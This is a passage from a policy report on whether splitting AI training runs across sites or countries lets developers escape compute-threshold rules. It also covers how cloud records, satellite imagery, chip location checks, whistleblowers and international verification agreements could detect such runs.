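The gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, an update comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If the sites exchange an update every 5 seconds, each one has to send data at

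1,600 gigabits ÷ 5 seconds = 320 gigabits per second

If they exchange one only every 100 steps, they have 500 seconds for it and need just 3.2 gigabits per second. (Real systems may send more or less than this, depending on how they combine and compress the updates.)

Ordinary internet connections cannot carry the 320 gigabits per second that a private fibre link can. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 by this method over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

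Ordinary data-parallel training is also fragile. Every site has to finish a step before any site can start the next, so one slow or broken site delays them all.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It is a form of local-update training, in which each site trains alone for many steps between exchanges. A round has four stages:

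1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements, update the shared model and begin the next round from there.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50 and two sites finish with 0.46 and 0.48. The average movement is −0.03, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.47. DiLoCo adds momentum, which pushes the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this produces much better models than simple averaging.

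The copies diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers let sites train for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one.

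On the same curve, three sites would need about 24% more compute than one. For a $500 million run, that adds $120 million, more than twice the surcharge assumed in the earlier example.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the method from 2025, divides the model into pieces that the sites exchange at different times. The network then carries a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts, and the sites can keep training while the data travels. They still have to keep pace with each other.

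Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each site works at its own speed and sends pieces of its model to a central coordinator. The coordinator combines the pieces that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site can rejoin later.

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper tested this by training a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures that would occur in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that could drop failed chips and continue. The models trained on the two systems averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests.

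*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

These results suggest that training across a handful of sites may lose less performance than the older figures imply. But the tests were small. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold. The team found that its method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow, but it has not published a test near frontier scale.

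### The largest public runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of split training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the chips, usually over the internet, and no central organisation is in control. In practice, most decentralised projects still have some central coordination.

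The internet runs are the easiest to study because their developers publish the details. The totals below use the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.9% |
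| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these, which was the largest run of its kind when the paper came out in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed, averaging about 17 per round. Anyone with suitable equipment could join without approval. Software checked whether each contribution improved the model and selected the best ones, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger) coordinated the rewards.

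The participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. They exchanged results for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, was about 82%.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, but Meta used about 1.8 times as much compute. The comparison is imprecise because the models were trained on different data. Clark also notes in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the run matched a model that was almost three years old.

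A model with more parameters does not always take a larger training run. 0G, a company that develops similar software, has trained a model with 107 billion parameters, but only for 4,000 steps and over a simulated network. It calls the run a proof of concept.

Frontier models take far more compute than any of these projects. Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B is not especially large among openly documented projects either. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that began in August 2026 and will take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it goes to plan, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

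However, Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest internet training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

They could cross the legal thresholds much sooner, because those stay fixed as frontier training runs grow. At 20-fold annual growth, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach 10^25 FLOP around spring 2027 and 10^26 by about the end of that year. Volunteers have assembled enough computing power to reach the lower figure before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold, although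 home computers are poorly suited to training language models.

### Electricity and other lawful reasons

Large developers split training runs mainly because they need more electricity than they can get at one site. A single cluster may need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* quotes the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts. Utilities are also wary of building expensive power lines for one customer that might go bankrupt. Several smaller customers in different regions would be easier to replace.

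In October 2025 Epoch AI published a design for a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect them. The design uses ordinary data-parallel training, so the copies of the model stay identical and lose no quality from drift between them.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters. Each training step takes about 5 seconds, and the sites need about 0.22 seconds to exchange gradients. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take no more than five extra days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The chips would cost another $150 billion.

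This estimate is very favourable to splitting, because it leaves out the extra engineering work and assumes all the sites are in one country. Each link would also need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable between the United States and Europe. Two sites using that entire cable would take almost 6 seconds to exchange one update, longer than the training step itself. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps would cut the delay to just over 1% of training time. A run of this size across the Atlantic would therefore need either local-update training or many new cables. The earlier model with 100 billion parameters would need only 320 gigabits per second, less than 0.2% of the cable's capacity.

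Developers have other reasons to split runs. Epoch AI estimates that training a model for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, a limit that frontier runs could reach around 2027. After that, a developer that wants to use more compute needs more chips, possibly at more sites. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine older and newer chips in one run. Kryś and colleagues note that split training could let organisations contribute private data without sending it abroad, which could help a developer comply with data protection law.

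Google and OpenAI have both trained single models across more than one site. Kryś and colleagues give Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 as examples, although the companies have not disclosed the distances between the sites. Google split its Gemini 2.5 run between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft has gone further by connecting a data centre in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, to another in Wisconsin through a dedicated fibre network (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2025). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of contracts to link its data centres by fibre.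 By November 2026, the need to link distant sites was common enough for suppliers to build products for it. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect AI clusters in different regions.

None of these accounts describes a frontier run that crossed a national border. INTELLECT-1 used chips on several continents, but it was far smaller than a frontier run. Microsoft may soon be able to attempt an international run. Its *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* announces new AI data centres in Norway and Britain and describes plans to link such sites into one network.

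Most developers would still rather use a single campus if they can power it. A split run has more points of failure, is harder to manage and requires permits from more authorities. A developer that trains across three countries also has to follow three sets of rules on construction, electricity and data. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to turn to split training for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

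### Rules for models and rules for clusters

The legal effect of splitting a run depends on what the rule counts. The EU, California and New York count the compute that goes into a model, including some later training, wherever the chips are. If a developer trains a model at three sites, each performing 4 × 10^24 FLOP, every site is well below the EU threshold, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds it. The developer therefore has the same duties as if it had used one site.

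Splitting a training run across sites can have a different result under a rule for clusters than under a rule for models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set one duty for models above 10^26 operations and another for clusters above 10^20 operations per second. It defined a cluster as machines located together in one data centre.

Suppose a developer had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on four clusters in different states, each with a speed of 6 × 10^19 operations per second. None of the clusters would have been large enough to report, although their combined speed was more than twice the limit. The developer would still have had to report the model, so the government would have known about the run, but not necessarily where all the chips were.

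Legislators can close this gap by counting linked sites together, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does, but deciding which sites are linked is difficult. Microsoft has more than 400 data centres on one global network, and treating them all as a single cluster would make little sense. A better test is whether the sites are being used to train the same model, but a company that rents out chips may not know what its customers are training or which other companies they rent from.

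Rules for clusters are useful even if developers can sometimes avoid them by splitting a run. They apply to the owner of the chips, who may be easier to find than the developer, and they can give officials information before a model exists.

### A model trained in three countries and sold in the EU

The Canadian developer from the earlier examples could split the training of its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model equally among Canada, Texas and Malaysia, renting the chips abroad from local companies. It could then sell the model in the EU.

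| Who | Rules that apply | Effect of splitting the run |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, because it sells the model in the EU | None, because the act counts the model's total compute |
| The data centre companies | Local law on matters such as construction and electricity; no AI Act duty merely for hosting the training | Each country regulates only the site on its territory |
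| The supplier of the Malaysian chips | The US licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia since 19 November 2026, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States | The requirement applies because one of the sites is in Malaysia |
| European firms that build products on the model | The AI Act's rules for their own products; a model provider's duties only if they modify the model substantially | None |

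Of these parties, only the developer has to notify the European Commission about the training run. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, because it has no office there. The laws of California and New York do not apply, because the model is below their 10^26 threshold.

Splitting the run has therefore not helped the developer under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and it has added a US licence requirement for part of its chip supply. It might help in a dispute over EU copyright law, but so would training the whole model in Canada.

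These rules are harder to apply to a run with many independent contributors. The AI Act places its duties on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. For a model like Covenant-72B, that would probably be the organisation that coordinated the run and published the result, rather than each person who lent chips. But a future network might have no coordinator and publish its model anonymously. The compute threshold would still cover the model, but the Commission would have trouble finding anyone to fine. Kryś and colleagues warn that there would be no obvious person to hold accountable, although no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote.

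### Does split training defeat compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in autumn 2024 that splitting training runs across sites might undermine compute thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* sets out his argument, focusing on proposals to make data centres verify the identity of their large customers. Checking every customer would be too burdensome, so the proposals used compute to decide which ones to check. California's SB 1047, for example, would have covered customers who used enough compute at a data centre to train a model covered by the bill. Ball pointed out that people can see from such a limit exactly how to avoid it, because they can divide a run among several data centres and stay below the limit at each one.

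Ball did not expect the leading AI companies to do this and was more concerned about other actors. He also doubted whether it would work, because in 2024 it was unclear whether a developer could split a run among data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, or how far apart the sites could be. But he expected progress because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it, including Chinese developers with limited access to American chips.

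Research since then has answered some of his technical doubts, though only at a small scale. Covenant-72B used chips from many independent owners, and Google's researchers have combined two generations of chips and trained across four distant regions.

His argument is convincing for rules that set a separate limit for each data centre. Ansari similarly notes that a customer who fails one provider's identity check can spread its work among others. But his argument about data centres does not extend to a compute threshold for the whole model. Splitting a run leaves the total compute unchanged, so a developer that crosses the threshold and does not report it is evading the rule, and the split only makes the breach harder to discover. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may arrange their hardware to evade registration and monitoring,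 and concludes that regulators must design rules that detect and prevent this.

Cost is another obstacle. With local-update training, a run hidden across many small sites would lose more performance than one split between a few large ones, so it would need more compute to produce an equally good model. If this doubled the cost of a $30 million run, the developer would pay an extra $30 million to avoid the $20 million compliance cost in the earlier example, and would still risk a fine. The calculation would be different if the run were banned.

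A secret run would also need many people to cooperate. Engineers have to keep the sites working together, and others have to arrange the chips, electricity and contracts. Any of them could report the run, and SB 53 protects some employees who do. A large company would have trouble keeping the run secret for months, while a small group could do so more easily but would find it harder to pay for the chips.

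Splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain effective and the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any improvement in split training themselves. They are more worried about what they call "compute structuring", in which someone divides a run among several cloud providers to escape oversight. The name comes from banking, where structuring means dividing a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Kryś and colleagues think new training methods have made compute structuring much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Whether regulators could detect it depends largely on whether cloud providers share information.

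Epoch AI also argues that if enforcement relies on finding large data centres, it cannot reach models that people can train without them. Those models are currently small by frontier standards, but they will become more capable as algorithms improve.

### No known case of splitting to escape a rule

No developer is publicly known to have split a training run to escape a compute rule. The large companies had strong practical reasons for their multi-site runs, and the organisers of Covenant-72B wanted to let more people take part in training large models. Kryś and colleagues discuss structuring only as a risk and report no example of it.

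No developer is known to have split a training run to evade compute rules. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attempt would probably stay secret. But developers have had little reason to try. The US reporting requirement for clusters lasted less than 15 months, and the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, so its identity checks never took effect. Splitting a run does not help developers avoid the thresholds now in force.

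Chinese developers have had a stronger incentive to split training runs since the November 2026 rule on remote access, but it is too early to tell whether any will do so to get around the rule.

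## Detection, penalties and agreements between states

A developer that hides a training run leaves traces with cloud providers, electricity companies, chip suppliers and its own staff. Each sees only part of the run. The chance of detection therefore depends on whether anyone combines these observations and passes them to an authority that can act.

| Source | What it can reveal | Status in December 2026 |
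|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Providers keep them for billing; no general US or EU duty to report large training runs |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Researchers use them; no compute rule relies on them |
| Chip registries and location checks | Where chips are | No complete public registry; the US Congress is considering mandatory checks |
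| Whistleblowers | False reports and secret runs | Legal protection in California and the EU; no rewards under the AI laws |
| Inspections | Whether chips and records match a company's reports | The European Commission can examine models; US officials check some exported chips; no international inspectors |

### What cloud providers can see

Governments already require airlines to verify passengers' identities and banks to keep records of payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a similar role for companies that supply computing power. These companies could protect models from theft, keep records of large jobs, verify what customers tell regulators and cut off customers who break the rules.

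Providers already have much of the necessary information. They know which customer rented which chips and for how long, because they bill for them, and they monitor network traffic and energy use to keep their equipment running. From these records they can probably tell whether a job is a large training run and estimate how much compute it took. Without access to the customer's code and data, they can't tell what data the customer used or whether it ran a safety test.

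Many frontier developers own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to computing power that a company supplies to itself. A regulator would still need to check those records against outside evidence, such as chip sales or electricity bills.

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models, but providers never had to do this routinely. The November 2026 rule on remote access restores some of the pressure to verify customers, because data centres now need to know where their customers' parent companies are headquartered. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. But the rule covers customers' identities,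 so it would not reveal an American developer that reported a false compute total.

### Detecting a run divided among providers

A single provider may see only a small part of a divided run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers could probably detect such runs together. Their argument has five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
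2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without violating the customer's privacy.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers share key information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The proposed method first sorts jobs by total compute, speed and the capacity of the links between machines. It classes a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the compute limit for a single job could be 10^24, because one training run may consist of many smaller jobs.

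The method then adds up each customer's suspected training jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange large amounts of data. Suppose a customer runs five jobs of 3 × 10^25 operations at three providers. No single job crosses the threshold, but the total of 1.5 × 10^26 does, so officials would examine the customer's activity more closely.

The fifth assumption means the system does not have to catch very slow runs. Seferis and Fist consider it good enough to force a hidden run to take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 2,700 H100s running continuously at 40% of top speed. Officials could therefore concentrate on customers with at least that much computing power.

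The conclusion comes from reasoning about the method, not from testing it. The public datasets of cloud jobs are not representative of frontier training, so nobody knows how many innocent customers the method would flag. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few customers can afford such large jobs.

The method also depends on the parts of a run exchanging data. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, each site sends 200 gigabytes per update. Even at one update every 500 seconds, it sends about 3.5 million gigabytes in 100 days, which a provider would notice. The method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently. Experiments with split training have become larger since those the paper cites, but the parts still exchange a lot of data.

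The fourth assumption is the furthest from being met. Providers share little of this information today, and Seferis and Fist write that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Three of the nine largest cloud and data centre companies that Heim and colleagues name are Chinese: Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

The paper does not model a country that stays out, but the consequences follow from the assumption. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three countries, and providers in only two of them share records. The central body would see 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. It might notice that the two visible jobs were exchanging data with an unknown site, but it could not calculate the total. If the whole run took place in the third country, the central body would have no record of it.

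### Which data centres are visible from outside

Outsiders can use satellites and electricity records to look for data centres without a provider's cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that they can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.) Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A data centre a tenth as large has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket.

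The estimate is based on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that level. Four facilities are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller ones. They also say that nobody can rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide them.

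A facility at this limit, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed, would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days and 10^26 in under ten months. A data centre with 1,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach the EU's threshold and might not be visible.

High electricity consumption can point officials to a site, but they need other evidence to learn what is happening there. Research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use that much power around the clock.

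Satellites and electricity meters are most useful for finding data centres that their owners should have declared, but they cannot measure how many operations go into a model. The EU and US state laws don't require owners to declare data centres, so a satellite image of one doesn't prove a violation.

### Following the chips

Another approach is to track chips from the factory. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers have already used sales data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But inspectors also need to know where the chips are, and a comparison of individual sites found the location of only about 15% of them.

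Location checks could help fill this gap. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

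*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). It considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

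CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a server can show that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether it is supposed to be there.

Confirming a chip's location doesn't show that it is being used lawfully. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A chip in Johor can be where the licence allows and still be training a model for a company that the rule on remote access covers.

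The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism against diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that audits should instead be random or come at short notice.

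The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the company fears that tracking would make foreign customers lose trust in it.

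The Chip Security Act's prospects improved in early December. AFP's *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes outrage in both parties over Nvidia chips that had reached China. By 8 December the House's annual defence bill included the act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report. The act was not yet law.

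### Employees and outside investigators

An engineer working on a training run may know its true size, which satellite images cannot show. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and EU rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

The number of people who know about a violation has a large effect on the chance that someone reports it. If each of N people independently has a probability r of reporting, the chance of at least one report is

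1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is 1%, a run that 20 people know about has an 18% chance of being reported, while one that 200 people know about has an 87% chance. The true difference may be smaller, because colleagues share loyalties and fears and so do not decide independently.

Rewards for whistleblowers could raise r, but rewards linked to fines add little where fines are low. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that does not appear to have become law, would create a similar programme for export violations. A 10% share of a $900 million fine would be $90 million, enough to outweigh the loss of a career. Under New York's law, the same share of a $1 million fine would be $100,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

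People outside the industry also find violations. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities, and traced the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Outside investigators can find out who bought equipment, but they are unlikely to detect a false compute total that exists only in a developer's internal records.

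### From a lead to a penalty

The deterrence condition assumed that detection always leads to punishment. In practice, officials must first receive a lead, then investigate it and finally prove the violation:

chance of a penalty = chance of a lead × chance of an investigation × chance of proof

If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of a penalty is 10%, which is about the level at which smuggling stopped being profitable in the earlier example.

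New technology for finding leads will not raise the chance of a penalty if investigators are already too busy. Suppose location checks raise the chance of a lead to 100%, but the agency can handle only as many cases as before. The chance that a lead is investigated falls to 20%, and the chance of a penalty is still 10%. More leads could help officials choose better cases, but the agency also needs more investigators to raise the total number of penalties.

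Inspectors can get some of the proof by comparing a developer's reported compute total with its chip logs, electricity use and staff accounts. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and evaluate models. Inspectors who visit only one site learn little about a training run that used several.

Penalties can take effect faster if cloud providers help to enforce the rules. A fine may come years after a model is finished, while a provider can stop an unlawful run before the developer benefits from it, which matters most under a ban. But a provider that acted on a false alarm could ruin a lawful run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so the law would have to allow quick appeals.

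### How an agreement closes the relocation gap

All these methods are weaker if a developer can move to a country that doesn't use them. Under the relocation condition given earlier, moving is worthwhile only if it costs less than (1 − q)k, where k is the cost of complying and q is the chance that the rule still applies after the move. An agreement between states raises q because the developer faces the same rule in its new country.

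Suppose complying with a country's ban on a model would cost its developer $5 billion in lost earnings. If q is 50%, the developer gains by moving only if the move costs less than $2.5 billion. If other countries adopt and enforce the same ban and q rises to 95%, that limit falls to $250 million, which is too little to rebuild a frontier developer's data centres elsewhere.

As more countries join a ban, those that stay out have more to gain, because developers that want to escape it have fewer places to go. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of cloud providers would also push AI work towards less strict countries unless governments adopted it together. An agreement therefore works better if its members also keep chips and cloud computing away from countries that refuse to join.

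Scher and colleagues (2025) combine these measures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22 FLOP. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10^23 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list other parts of the proposal, including capping chip production, controlling exports, limiting cloud access for countries outside the agreement and consolidating chips into monitored facilities.

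The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would have banned the training of DeepSeek V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been legal but subject to monitoring.

The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but five years to reach 10^24. A cluster below the limit could therefore run small experiments but could not exceed the main cap in a reasonable time.

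Members could not use satellites to enforce such a limit, because it is more than 600 times lower than the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider data centres reliably visible. Members would have to track new chips and rely on honest declarations of existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and watching declared facilities are feasible even at low limits, and that finding undeclared facilities will be the first task to become impossible.

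Two other proposals in the comparison would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A higher cap is easier to enforce and allows today's models. But lowering it later to keep up with better algorithms would make enforcement harder again.

### Six layers of verification

Declarations are useful only if rivals can check them without learning each other's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

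1. Security features inside AI chips record or limit what the chips do.
2. Devices attached to network cables monitor the data passing between chips.
3. Separate sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview people who work on AI.
6. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared activity.

The layers protect against different failures. A country might distrust security features in chips that its rival designed, but it could check them against sensors that both sides had examined. Neither would help at a secret data centre with no sensors, but a whistleblower or an intelligence agency might.

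Several weak layers can together make detection fairly likely. If each of the six layers independently has a 10% chance of finding a violation within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. This probability would be lower if one event, such as the expulsion of all inspectors, disabled several layers at once.

Much of the equipment is still at the research stage. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but they require governments to let outsiders question their scientists and to protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be harder than building the sensors.

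### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to study how much monitoring an agreement needs. In its model, two rival countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months while safety research continues. Each can keep the agreement or secretly continue the paused work. The table gives the results for one country, in invented units.

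| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it resumes development and both countries are back in the race, with a payoff of 1.0. With a detection probability p, the expected payoff from cheating is

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

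The expected payoff from cheating equals 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement, when the probability of detection, p, is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. A higher probability makes cheating unprofitable. These payoffs leave out the cost of monitoring, which both countries bear whether or not they cheat. At 32%, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of monitoring deters a government that weighs the payoffs but would not reliably stop a reckless one.

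Detecting cheating helps only if it happens within the response window, the time before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns much from the leader, and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

The leader's window to react shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips for its secret programme and catches up faster, even though the leader's visible advantage is unchanged.

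The required detection probability stays at 32%, so monitors must discover violations faster when the window is shorter. If they discover violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). A 12-month window requires a rate of about 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the required rate.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. Cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 units times the monthly rate. The highest rate they will pay for is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 per month. That rate is enough only while the window is longer than about 6.9 months.

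| Months into the pause | Response window | Discoveries per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation can therefore last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start.

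These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and on control of AI. The results also depend on other assumptions. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the countries could begin an agreement only if monitoring were cheaper than in the main example.

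The threat to resume the race must also be believable. Gan tests a much more dangerous race, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but cooperation can last only until month 10.4.

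In the model, a pause that doesn't limit chip production becomes harder to enforce every month. The production caps proposed by Scher and colleagues would slow this, and if neither country's computing power grew, the response window would not shrink.

### Deterring a state and deterring a firm
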